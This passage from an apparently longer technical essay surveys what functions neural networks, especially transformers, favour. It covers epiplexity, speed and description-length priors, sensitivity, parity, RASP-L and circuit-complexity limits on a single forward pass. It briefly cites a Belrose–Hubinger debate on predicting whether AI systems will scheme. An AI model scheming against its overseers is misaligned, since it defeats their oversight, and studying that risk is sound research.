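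Davidovich and Ringel did not test this explanation. They added the 40-layer networks to check whether the failures came from too little depth, and those networks failed too. Jacot's account of circuits that work in sequence suggests that training may not find a serial method even when a network is deep enough for one. Davidovich and Ringel suspect that their ceilings are too high, and that infinitely wide transformers mostly favour fairly simple functions that involve few parts of the input. That preference would apply below the ceiling, but it would not necessarily favour speed.

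### Description length for an observer with limited time

K^t, the time-limited description length defined earlier, applies to a single string that a program must reproduce exactly. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a version for random data, where even the best model leaves something unpredictable. Among the programs p that finish within t steps, they choose the one that minimises the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data X with its help:

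p* = the program that minimises |p| + E[log 1/p(X)]

Here p(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data, and E is the average over possible data. They then split the total into two parts:

S_t(X) = |p*| and H_t(X) = E[log 1/p*(X)]

The epiplexity, S_t, is the amount of structure that a predictor limited to t steps can find in the data. The time-bounded entropy, H_t, is the amount of information that looks random to that predictor. A series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every outcome. Its time-bounded entropy is one bit per flip.

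Pseudorandom generators show how much the time limit matters. A generator is a short, fast program that can expand a random 256-bit seed into, for example, a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2^256 seeds, find the right one, and describe the million bits in 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that if no polynomial-time test can tell a generator's output from true randomness, then for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it.

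Neither K^t nor Levin's Kt captures this effect. A short program that contains the seed can reproduce the output quickly, so the output counts as simple under both measures, which leave out the time needed to find the seed. In Finzi and colleagues' definition, the program must calculate, within the time limit, the probability of whatever data it receives, so it would have to search for the seed. This is closer to a network's situation, because a network must also make predictions without information about how its input was generated.

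Finzi and colleagues found similar differences in transformers trained on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight entries defines the rule. The transformers received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

All the rules have equally short programs that run for the same number of steps, but the results were very different. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps shift the row, and the transformers learned this quickly. Under rule 30, they made no progress, as if the output were random. Under rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide, they kept improving as training continued, and the measured epiplexity was high.

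In another experiment, transformers predicted eight steps of Rule 30 as well as possible. They could therefore learn the rule itself, and the difficulty seems to come from the number of steps, although the set-ups also differed in other ways. A limit on serial steps would explain this, but so would a strong preference for fewer steps.

### A deadline or a price for time

Another experiment with rule 54 helps to distinguish time-limited description length from Kt. Some models predicted the final row directly. Others, which Finzi and colleagues call looped, wrote out the intermediate rows first, much as a language model does in its chain of thought. With little computation, the direct models did better. They improved gradually and their epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning more about the moving patterns and their collisions. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the looped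 models suddenly became better and had much lower epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the short program that applies the rule repeatedly.

Kt would favour that short program much earlier. Applying a rule 48 times to 64 cells takes about 3,000 cell updates, which adds about 12 bits to Kt. A catalogue of patterns and collisions is surely longer than the eight-entry rule by far more than 12 bits. A learner that followed Kt would therefore apply the rule repeatedly, whereas the direct models apparently learned the longer description. A shorter program could not make up for their lack of time, as one would expect if time is a fixed limit.

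Kt includes a penalty for running time, which cancels out when every weight setting takes the same time to run. Time-limited description length therefore describes a fixed forward pass better than Kt does. But it leaves out the extra weights that an ordinary network needs to repeat a step in separate layers. Because of those extra weights, an ordinary network could strongly favour fewer serial steps, even though its running time never changes.

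The direct models' behaviour fits either a fixed time limit or this penalty per layer. To tell which explanation is right, one could train a network with more layers than it needs to apply the rule the required number of times, and check whether it still learns the catalogue.

Finzi and colleagues' measurements don't settle the question either, because they designed epiplexity to compare data sets, not to describe the bias of networks. They estimate program length from how fast networks learn, using either prequential coding, as Marty and colleagues did, or a stricter method in which one network learns from data generated by another. In both cases, the networks under study determine what counts as a short description. The time limit in these estimates covers the whole training run as well as the predictions, so it is far longer than a forward pass takes. Finzi and colleagues mention in a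 footnote that their definition could be adapted by replacing "all programs that finish within t steps" with the functions that a given network can learn.

### Learners that average over fast programs

In *From SLT to AIT*, AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq analyses a learner with a fixed time limit. The learner considers every program of a fixed length on a machine that has limited memory and stops after a set number of steps. It gives all these programs the same weight at first, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. Functions with short descriptions start with an advantage because there are many ways to pad a short program with meaningless bits. If a function needs only K bits, at least about one program in 2^K computes it. The learner does not penalise slower programs as long as they finish within the step limit.

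Bushnaq proves that for any predictor q that meets the limits,

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of q + length of the shortest program for q

where loss is again measured in bits and the shortest program must also meet the limits. If q takes 10,000 bits to describe, the learner loses at most 10,000 bits more than q over all the data it will ever see, or 0.01 bits per example over a million examples. The bound doesn't assume that the inputs keep coming from the same source. It therefore still applies if, for example, a learner trained on outdoor photographs later receives indoor ones.

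He derives a parallel bound for a learner that averages over all the weight settings of a neural network:

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of f + log₂(V/V_ε) + nε

Here f is the function that some weight setting computes, V is the volume of the whole weight space, and V_ε is the volume of the settings whose predictions stay within a tolerance ε of f's on every possible input. The middle term takes the place of program length. If one part in 2^5,000 of the weight space matches f closely enough, f counts as 5,000 bits long. The last term accounts for the tolerance over n examples.

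The two bounds have the same form, but the two learners may still differ. They would be alike if every function with a short, fast program also took up a large share of weight space, and vice versa. Bushnaq thinks that functions with a large share of weight space probably do have short, fast programs, because a universal machine with enough time can simulate any network. But a short, fast program probably doesn't guarantee a large share of weight space for networks in general. His definition of a network is so broad that it includes families of polynomials, and he doubts that those favour the same functions as a universal machine.

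He had hoped to prove the other direction for networks that can simulate a universal machine within limits on time and memory, such as transformers that write a chain of thought. The proof was harder than he expected, and he now suspects that the ability to simulate such a machine may not be enough. His examples do not include networks limited to a single forward pass, which have the strictest time limit. For those networks, nobody has shown that the functions filling most of the weight space are the ones with the shortest programs that meet the limit.

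The bound also assumes a learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows one path through them. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry had discussed this problem with an earlier version of the idea. Dmitry argued that which solutions training can find matters even more than the prior, because training must reach a solution from a random starting point through small changes, each an improvement on the last. Training might never reach the solution with the shortest description, even if that solution runs within the time limit. Bushnaq agreed that this matters a lot for what networks can learn.

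## The case that none of these priors describes networks

Description-length, circuit and speed priors rank programs or circuits that differ in size or running time. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that none of them applies to neural networks, because training adjusts the weights of a single arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time stay the same. She made this argument to Evan Hubinger in an online exchange about whether one can predict if AI systems will scheme by counting the possible networks that would. Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does. Belrose didn't see how and asked for an example.

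### Fixed size and the initial weights

A learner of fixed size can still favour functions with short descriptions or small circuits. Bushnaq's learner is restricted to programs of one fixed length, but it favours functions with short descriptions because more of its programs compute them. Buzaglo and colleagues' wide networks likewise favour functions that small networks can compute.

Belrose's objection works better against speed priors, because a penalty on running time has no effect when every candidate takes equally long. It also points to a gap in Hubinger's reply. A network's architecture determines how much of the weight space each function takes up, and Bushnaq himself doubts that a short program always takes up a large share. Only measurement or a proof about a given architecture can show whether a short program does so there.

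A commenter on Hubinger's essay about speed priors thought that the most important prior is how likely a function is under the distribution of initial weights, and that priors over programs are a poor guide to large random networks. Training hardly changes the internal features of an infinitely wide network, so a simple or fast circuit that random weights rarely produce would have almost no influence on the output.

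The commenter's prior is the prior over functions, which has the advantage of taking the real architecture into account. But it doesn't compete with the other views, because they are attempts to describe it. We can say that a network favours the functions its random weights produce without knowing which functions those are. A rival description has to be based on a property of functions that one can check without sampling networks, and researchers have proposed several that refer to neither programs nor circuits.

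### Sensitivity, degree and frequency

The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs:

as(f) = Σ_i Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)]

For 101-bit inputs, a function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1. The majority function, which returns the more common digit, has a sensitivity of about 8, because a single flip changes the answer only when the two digits are almost equally common. A random function has a sensitivity of about 50. Parity has the maximum of 101, because every flip changes the answer.

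Polynomial degree is closely related. If the two binary values are written as −1 and 1, every function is a unique weighted sum of products of its inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. The function that returns the first bit is x₁, with degree 1. The majority of three bits is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, with degree 3. Parity is the single product x₁x₂…x_n, with degree n. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks favour low degree. For example, if x₂ equals 1 in every training example, x₁ and x₁x₂ fit equally well, and a learner that favours low degree picks x₁.

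Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard identity that connects the two measures. If λ_P is the coefficient of the product of the inputs in the set P, and |P| is the number of inputs in that set, then

as(f) = Σ_P λ_P² |P|

Sensitivity is the average degree of the products, weighted by their squared coefficients. For the majority of three bits, the four squared coefficients are each 1/4, so the sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

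Frequency plays the same role for functions of real numbers. Any such function on a grid is a sum of waves, and a function that changes abruptly needs waves of high frequency. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, in *Neural Redshift* (2024), score a function by the average frequency k of its waves, weighted by their sizes a_k:

C(f) = Σ k a_k / Σ a_k

A function made of a wave of size 3 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 1 at frequency 9 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 9)/4 = 3.

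These measures can rank functions very differently from program length. Suppose a function of 20 bits returns 1 for a patternless 1% of its inputs and 0 for the rest. Its sensitivity is about 0.4, lower than that of a function that copies one bit, but a program for it needs about 85,000 bits to list the exceptions. Parity, by contrast, has a short program and a small circuit, but no function has a higher sensitivity or degree.

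### Why transformers struggle with parity

Transformers have great difficulty learning the parity of long inputs, and what they learn on short inputs fails on longer ones. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak showed that transformers can represent parity by building one by hand, but could not find a similar solution by training. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory, learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer inputs. Neither program length nor circuit size can explain this difference, because both are the same for parity whichever network is learning it.

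Hahn and Rofin trace the difficulty to attention, which averages over the input. Changing one of n digits therefore alters the signal at the other positions by only about 1/n, yet for parity that small change must reverse the answer. The network can amplify the change with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides a signal by its spread and so magnifies it greatly when the spread is small. Longer inputs need more amplification, which also magnifies any small error in the weights.

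They prove this by nudging all the weights slightly in a random direction and measuring the average squared change in the output. For a transformer that computes f and always answers −1 or 1, very long inputs give

average squared change ≥ as(f)/n − a small term

even for arbitrarily small nudges. The small term shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, as(f)/n is 1, and the change is as large as if the network had stopped answering and returned 0. For majority, as(f)/n approaches zero, so the theorem predicts no such fragility.

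The weights with which a transformer computes parity therefore occupy a small region of weight space, surrounded by weights that compute less sensitive functions. Random weights rarely fall in that region, and training has difficulty finding it and staying there. This also explains why solutions fail on longer inputs, since a deviation in the weights that doesn't change the answer at 20 digits can make it wrong at 200.

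Hahn and Rofin's experiments support this account. They trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect grew with input length. For majority and for returning the first bit, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When they trained a transformer on 25-bit parity, the error dropped suddenly just as the network became more sensitive to these changes.

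They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs to random ten-bit functions. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially with few examples. To check whether fragility was involved, they trained new transformers on the complete truth tables of both the learned functions and the originals. The networks that fitted the learned functions were less fragile than those that fitted the originals.

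The theorem describes the shape of the error around a solution, not the path training takes. It holds in the limit of long inputs and covers transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, whereas in most language models each position can attend only to what came before. Hahn and Rofin speculate that the problem comes from a general limit on parallel computation with a fixed number of layers. The problem disappears when the model writes down the parity so far after each bit, because each step then depends on only two bits.

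Many experiments use a different task, sparse parity, in which only k of the n bits count and the learner has to find out which ones. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) predicts that some ordinary transformer can learn the parity of all the bits but not parities of large hidden subsets. A transformer that mostly ignores position averages all the inputs in its first layer, and this average reveals the number of ones. There are 184,756 possible hidden subsets of 10 bits out of 20, and no smaller subset gives any information about the answer. This makes the task hard for gradient descent on most architectures. Results on hidden subsets therefore measure both how well a network tolerates sensitive functions and how well it finds the relevant bits.

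### Noise and competing solutions

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, on noisy inputs. They computed the right answer from a clean string of bits, but flipped each bit with probability p before showing the string to the network. They wanted to know whether the network would still learn the function that gives the right answers for clean strings.

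The median transformer learned the majority of a few hidden bits better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four hidden bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs when there was noise, although the two did about equally well without it. But these functions are unusual because, for parity and for the majority of an odd number of bits, the best way to predict the answer from a noisy string is to apply the function to that string. A network that simply minimises its errors on noisy data therefore learns the right function.

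For most functions the best guess is a different, less sensitive function, because noise blurs fine distinctions. Peters and colleagues prove that for a random function of many bits, the sensitivity of the best guess is on average about

(n/π) × arccos(2p(1−p) / (p² + (1−p)²))

With 100 bits and a quarter of them flipped, this is about 30, compared with 50 for the function itself. The researchers trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight hidden bits. The networks came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but usually failed to learn the original function.

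That failure could simply be good learning, since the less sensitive function makes fewer errors on the noisy data. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which the original and a much less sensitive function make almost equally many errors. Transformers still moved towards the less sensitive one. LSTMs failed for another reason, by memorising the training data. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the original, but only for a narrow range of settings. (The abstract describes the term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula rewards it.)

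This is good evidence that transformers have a bias related to sensitivity, since changing the reward for sensitivity changed which function they learned. It does not rule out a preference for short programs or small circuits, because the less sensitive function may also be simpler by those measures.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with fully connected networks on the parity of a hidden half of the input bits, with some of the labels wrong. Transformers tolerated the wrong labels better but had trouble with long inputs, which fully connected networks handled better. Fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but more data could hurt transformers. A transformer run with 240,000 examples, twice the width and twice as many training steps gave worse results than one with 8,000 examples. The transformers' accuracy on the training examples stayed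 low at large data sizes, so they were learning too slowly rather than generalising badly.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks and, unlike those networks, were trained with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), both of which discourage memorising. The dependence on the training budget is still a problem for any account based only on a prior, because a function can be hard to learn even when it is the only one that fits.

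### Changing the bias by changing the units

If networks in general favoured simple functions, small changes to their design should not remove the preference. Teney and colleagues tested this on untrained networks with two inputs. They gave each network random weights, evaluated it on a grid, and measured the complexity of its output by frequency, polynomial order and compressed file size.

The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, had the largest effect on complexity. With ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, nearly all the random networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. The Oxford group had found the same contrast between ReLU and tanh. Residual connections, as in ResNets, kept complexity low for every activation.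 Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together raised complexity, while width had no effect on it.

Teney and colleagues also built a network out of waves of all frequencies, so that random weights favoured no frequency and produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless on new inputs. Gradient descent alone therefore can't explain networks' preference for simple functions.

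A design that produces simple functions isn't always the best one. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used an algorithm to design the activation function, which they represented as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce errors on data that the inner loop had not used. The final curve could replace ReLU in new networks.

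The search barely improved image classification. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that engineers already use. When the network instead had to output the value of a handwritten digit as a number, the search found more irregular curves that made the network clearly more accurate. On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned curves matched them. In such data, a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learned curves could also remove the delay in grokking.

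In most of these cases, the better networks had learned more complex functions. But on photographs of house numbers, networks with the same measured complexity differed in accuracy depending on their activation functions. The activation function therefore changes more than complexity.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied a similar search to transformers to test whether a design that suits one task suits others. They replaced the activation function and the function that sets the attention weights, then froze the new versions and trained fresh networks with them. On four-digit addition and a task with nested arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times faster than a well-tuned standard transformer. Few of these gains carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed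 order. Many designs did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they were not built for.

On English text and computer code, the gains were smaller but transferred much better. The standard transformer's bias seems to suit language fairly well and arithmetic poorly. Teney and colleagues did not try to optimise one design for several algorithmic tasks at once, so the conflict between tasks may come partly from how narrowly they tuned each design.

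### What this means for a universal measure

Any complexity measure that depends only on the function gives parity the same score whether a transformer or a recurrent network computes it, and gives a jagged function the same score whether the network uses ReLU or sine activations. But these networks differ greatly in how readily they learn or produce such functions. So no such measure, whether it counts bits, gates, steps or sensitive inputs, can describe the inductive bias of every network.

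The components engineers have settled on, such as ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation, mostly push random networks towards simple functions. In Teney and colleagues' 2024 measurements, frequency, polynomial order and compressed size also agreed closely. Paren notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a simple function, and lists other measures, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes and the number of weights a model needs. Paren expects all of them to agree closely outside carefully constructed cases. If so, the weaker claim that common architectures favour simple functions can be roughly true under any of these measures. But the safety question concerns cases where the measures disagree, so their agreement elsewhere doesn't help answer it.

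### A language fitted to transformers

One response is to keep looking for the shortest program, but in a language that matches the network. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues did this for transformers in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023). They started from RASP, a language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what a transformer can compute. A program can apply the same operation at every position, or let each position select earlier positions and combine their values, as attention does. It can't contain loops or branches.

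RASP permits some programs that are hard for transformers to learn, so Zhou and colleagues designed a restricted version called RASP-L. Its numbers are small integers, and a program can compare two positions or move to the next one but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They proposed that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. Under their more cautious RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to succeed on inputs longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail on longer inputs.

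This is a preference for short descriptions, but in RASP-L it resembles the preferences for fast computations and small circuits. RASP-L has no loops, so a program that would take a trillion steps to run can't be short. Each basic line becomes at most one layer of the transformer, so a short program also needs few serial steps and few layers of weights.

Copying shows that the choice of language matters. It always takes a short program in an ordinary programming language, but in RASP-L it is easy only if no symbol repeats. The network can then find where the symbol it just wrote appears in the original string and output the one that follows. If symbols repeat, it has to keep track of exact positions, which RASP-L makes difficult. Transformers trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, but failed on longer strings when the strings used only two symbols.

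Other tasks followed the same pattern. Transformers that learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 150. Transformers trained to sort or to find the most frequent symbol also did well on longer inputs. Those trained on parity or ordinary addition, however, did no better than chance when inputs were only five symbols longer than in training.

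The researchers knew about many of these failures when they designed RASP-L, so the match is partly built in. Hahn and Rofin point out that unrestricted RASP has a simple program for parity. As Sterkenburg argues, one can always find a language in which a given learner favours short descriptions. Changing the task is a better test. Zhou and colleagues changed addition so that its RASP-L program became shorter. They added markers to help the network line up the digits, and asked for the last digit of the answer first, so that each carry depended only on digits already available. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers correctly, even with the longest possible chains of carries.

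They present the conjecture as a way to predict success, without claiming that the trained weights implement the shortest program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* gives a reason to doubt that short programs are easy to learn. A large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, and training has to find one that already reduces errors before building on it.

### What later work has proved

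Later work replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a more precise language whose formulas count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. For example, "more a's than b's" is written #[a] > #[b]. Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner trained on long enough inputs eventually gives the right answer at all lengths, for tasks in a class that includes C-RASP. Their proof does not establish how long the training inputs must be. Chen, Ma and Li, in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), found limits on this length for some simple kinds of formula. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues then proved in 2026 that no algorithm can compute such a limit for C-RASP as a whole.

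Parity restricted to strings with at most a fixed number of a's was also an apparent counterexample. C-RASP has a formula for this version, though not for unrestricted parity, so transformers should learn it and apply it to longer strings. In experiments, they failed even when the maximum number of a's was moderate.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues explain this by the size of the formula in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026). To check that a string has an even number of a's and no more than 100, a formula has to list the permitted counts 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100, which takes 51 cases. To check that it has more than 100, the formula only needs the number 100, which takes seven binary digits. They prove that for two restricted forms of C-RASP, a number of examples exponential in the size of the formula is enough. That number grows exponentially with the maximum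 in the even-number task, but only as a power of the threshold in the more-than-100 task, which transformers learned almost perfectly.

The explanation again requires the program to be short, which the formal version had replaced with the requirement that a formula exist. It fits the experiments but doesn't prove that transformers fail for this reason. The exponential number is an upper limit, so fewer examples might be enough. The learner in the proof also checks every formula up to a given size against the data, whereas gradient descent may miss a short formula.

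## What a single forward pass can compute

Training can only produce functions that the network can compute. Some functions with very short programs seem impossible for any transformer with a fixed number of layers to compute in one forward pass, because they need more serial steps than the pass provides. Description-length, speed and circuit priors differ most on short programs that run for a long time, so it matters which of these programs the limit excludes.

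### Circuits of constant depth

A transformer processes all the positions in a text in parallel, and only its layers run one after another. A 32-layer transformer therefore carries out 32 serial rounds of computation whether the text has ten symbols or 10,000, although the total work grows with the length of the text.

A limit on depth rules out no function when all inputs have the same length, because a large enough lookup table can hold every answer. Theorists therefore fix the number of layers and let the input length n grow. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey this work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and explain that circuits are the natural comparison because both circuits and transformers compute in parallel through a fixed series of layers.

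The most important class here is TC0. It contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates whose depth stays constant as the input length n grows and whose number of gates grows at most as a power of n. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and checks whether at least k of them, or at most k of them, are 1, so a single gate can compute a majority vote. Circuits limited to AND, OR and NOT gates give the smaller class AC0, which does not include majority.

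Each circuit handles a single input length, so solving a problem takes a separate circuit for each length. The definition usually also requires one simple program that can generate all the circuits, a condition called uniformity. Without it, the circuit for each length could contain a stored answer to a problem that no program can solve.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that every problem a fixed-depth transformer can solve is in TC0, if its numbers have about log n bits of precision. A transformer layer mainly multiplies numbers, adds up long lists of them and divides, and threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth. Each layer can therefore be written as a constant-depth circuit, and the total depth stays constant because the number of layers is fixed.

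The assumption about precision matters because early proofs that transformers can run any program relied on infinitely precise numbers. With about log n bits, a number can identify any position in a text of length n (ten bits are enough for 1,024 positions) but cannot hold a copy of the whole text. Precision that stays fixed as n grows is too restrictive because, as *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) points out, a position that attends equally to n others gives each a weight of 1/n, which eventually rounds to zero. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) showed that transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits grows much faster, as a power of n.

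### What is proved and what is conjectured

To show that transformers can't solve a problem, one also has to show that the problem is outside TC0. Complexity theorists have very few such proofs, so they rely on conjectures that TC0 is smaller than certain other classes. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n, and L contains those that a program can solve with memory proportional to log n. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Each class contains the ones before it, and all of them contain TC0.

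A problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class converts easily into it. If TC0 contained a complete problem for some class, TC0 would contain that whole class.

| Problem | Fixed-depth transformers cannot solve it at all lengths if |
|---|---|
| Working out whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR 1 is true | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding whether a path connects two nodes in a network | TC0 ≠ L |
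| Finding whether a set of facts and if-then rules is contradictory | TC0 ≠ P |
| Finding values that make a logical formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Computing the permanent of a table of numbers | proved |

The conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1 implies the other three. An especially short program solves the third problem by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows.

The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, one for each way of picking exactly one number from every row and column. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that it is outside the strictly uniform version of TC0 in which Chiang places transformers. Together, the two results show, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer cannot compute the permanent in a single forward pass. But the permanent is so hard to compute that nobody would expect a forward pass to do it for large tables.

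Merrill and Sabharwal note that the results apply only to long enough inputs, so a transformer may solve any of these problems when n is small. They add that the results mostly concern perfect solutions, so a transformer might still be right on most inputs, and that they don't cover a model that gains extra serial steps by reading back its own output.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without relying on any unproven conjecture. It applies to decoders, the transformers behind current language models, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. In their task, the input lists L lookup tables in reverse order of use, followed by a set of keys. Almost every look-up needs both the previous result and a key. The positions that hold the tables can't attend to the keys, which come later, so they can't combine the tables in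 advance.

A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve this task even if it is very small. A decoder with L layers fails whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (attention mechanisms that work side by side in a layer), d is the length of the list of numbers each head works with, and p is the number of bits in each number. One missing layer therefore makes an enormous difference on long enough texts.

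However, the texts have to be extremely long. With two layers, the right-hand side is n^(1/256), or about 1.06 for a text of a million symbols, which every real network exceeds. To exclude a two-layer network for which H × d × p is 1,000, the text would need 10^768 symbols. The theorem shows that depth can matter in principle, but gives no useful limit for an actual model. It also depends on the one-way attention of decoders. If every position can attend to the whole text, about log L layers are enough for the same task, and proving a similar lower limit for such transformers would solve a long-standing open problem about circuits.

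### Composing 1,024 permutations

One example task is to work out the final arrangement of five cups in a row after 1,024 instructions, each of which rearranges them. A short program can do this with a loop that keeps track of the current arrangement. The loop starts with the result of the first instruction and combines it with one more instruction at each step, so it takes 1,023 steps.

The instructions have to stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way, so neighbours can be combined in pairs, as in the tree of gates for parity. After one round there are 512 combined instructions, and after ten rounds there is only one. The total is still 1,023 compositions, but they take ten serial steps.

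If the network must also give the arrangement after every instruction, it can still finish in ten rounds. In each round, a position combines the stretch of instructions it has covered with the stretch just before it, which doubles the length covered. This takes about 9,200 compositions, nine times as many as the loop uses.

Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 instructions, but a million instructions would take 20. Some similar tasks can be done in the same number of rounds at every length. For example, a threshold circuit can find the parity of a string in constant depth by counting the ones, because their order doesn't matter. With permutations, order affects the result. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order. For up to four objects, the task still reduces to a fixed number of stages of counting and remembering.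 With five or more, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes, the problem is complete for NC1. A fixed-depth method therefore exists only if TC0 = NC1.

### Shortcuts and their cost

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, extended pairwise composition to any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and moves to a new state:

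q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

A finite automaton updates its state by the rule q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where q_t is the state after t symbols, σ_t is the symbol just read, and δ is the machine's table of moves. "Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" calls a transformer that computes these states a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length T. The paper proves that every such automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to log T.

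Shortcuts need more width than loops. A loop stores only the current state. A shortcut has to process the middle of the input before it has computed the machine's state at that point, so for each stretch of input it records where that stretch would lead from every possible state. For a machine with |Q| states, Liu and colleagues' construction needs attention width proportional to |Q| and a number of other units proportional to |Q|². This is feasible for five cups, but a program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, so the construction is useless for most non-trivial programs.

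Automata that break down into counters and simple memory units have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with T. Their width does grow with T, because the network must store an answer for every total a counter might reach. The width can also grow doubly exponentially with the number of states. Some shortcuts are much smaller. Two layers can be enough to simulate a robot that moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor is.

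To see whether training finds shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata with inputs of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one for permutations of five objects, the best network was more than 99% accurate on new inputs of the same length. The networks had seen at most a million sequences, far too few for memorisation to explain this accuracy. The more complex automata needed more layers. But training was unstable, and these results are from the best of 20 runs.

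In the corridor task, some attention heads detected the walls much as the two-layer construction does. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the other networks use the methods in their proofs.

On inputs longer than those in training, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply, while recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy. For parity, Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformer adds up the ones and then looks up whether the total is odd or even, which fails for totals it has rarely seen. Accuracy also fell when they kept the length the same but changed the proportion of ones, which supports this explanation. Varying the position labels during training helped with longer inputs but didn't solve the problem. A loop avoids the problem because its state is always 0 or 1, however many ones it has read.

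### Adding depth, width or padding

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, worked out how many layers a shortcut takes in a realistic transformer. For any problem that a finite automaton can solve, a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers is enough for inputs of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 permutations this is 45 layers. A looped transformer needs more computation, 89 layers in all, but it stores the weights of only 17 and can use them for inputs of any length. By the formula, 32 ordinary layers are enough for 64 permutations and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which don't follow from the formula.)

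They then trained ordinary transformers on sequences of even permutations of five objects, which are just as hard as the full set in this respect. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best network was still at least 95% accurate. The results followed

layers ≈ 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

By this fit, 24 layers can handle about 310 permutations, whereas the construction in the proof guarantees only 16. The trained networks either found a method that needs fewer layers or benefited from being allowed some errors. For 1,024 permutations the fit gives 32 layers, but this extrapolates beyond the deepest networks in the experiment.

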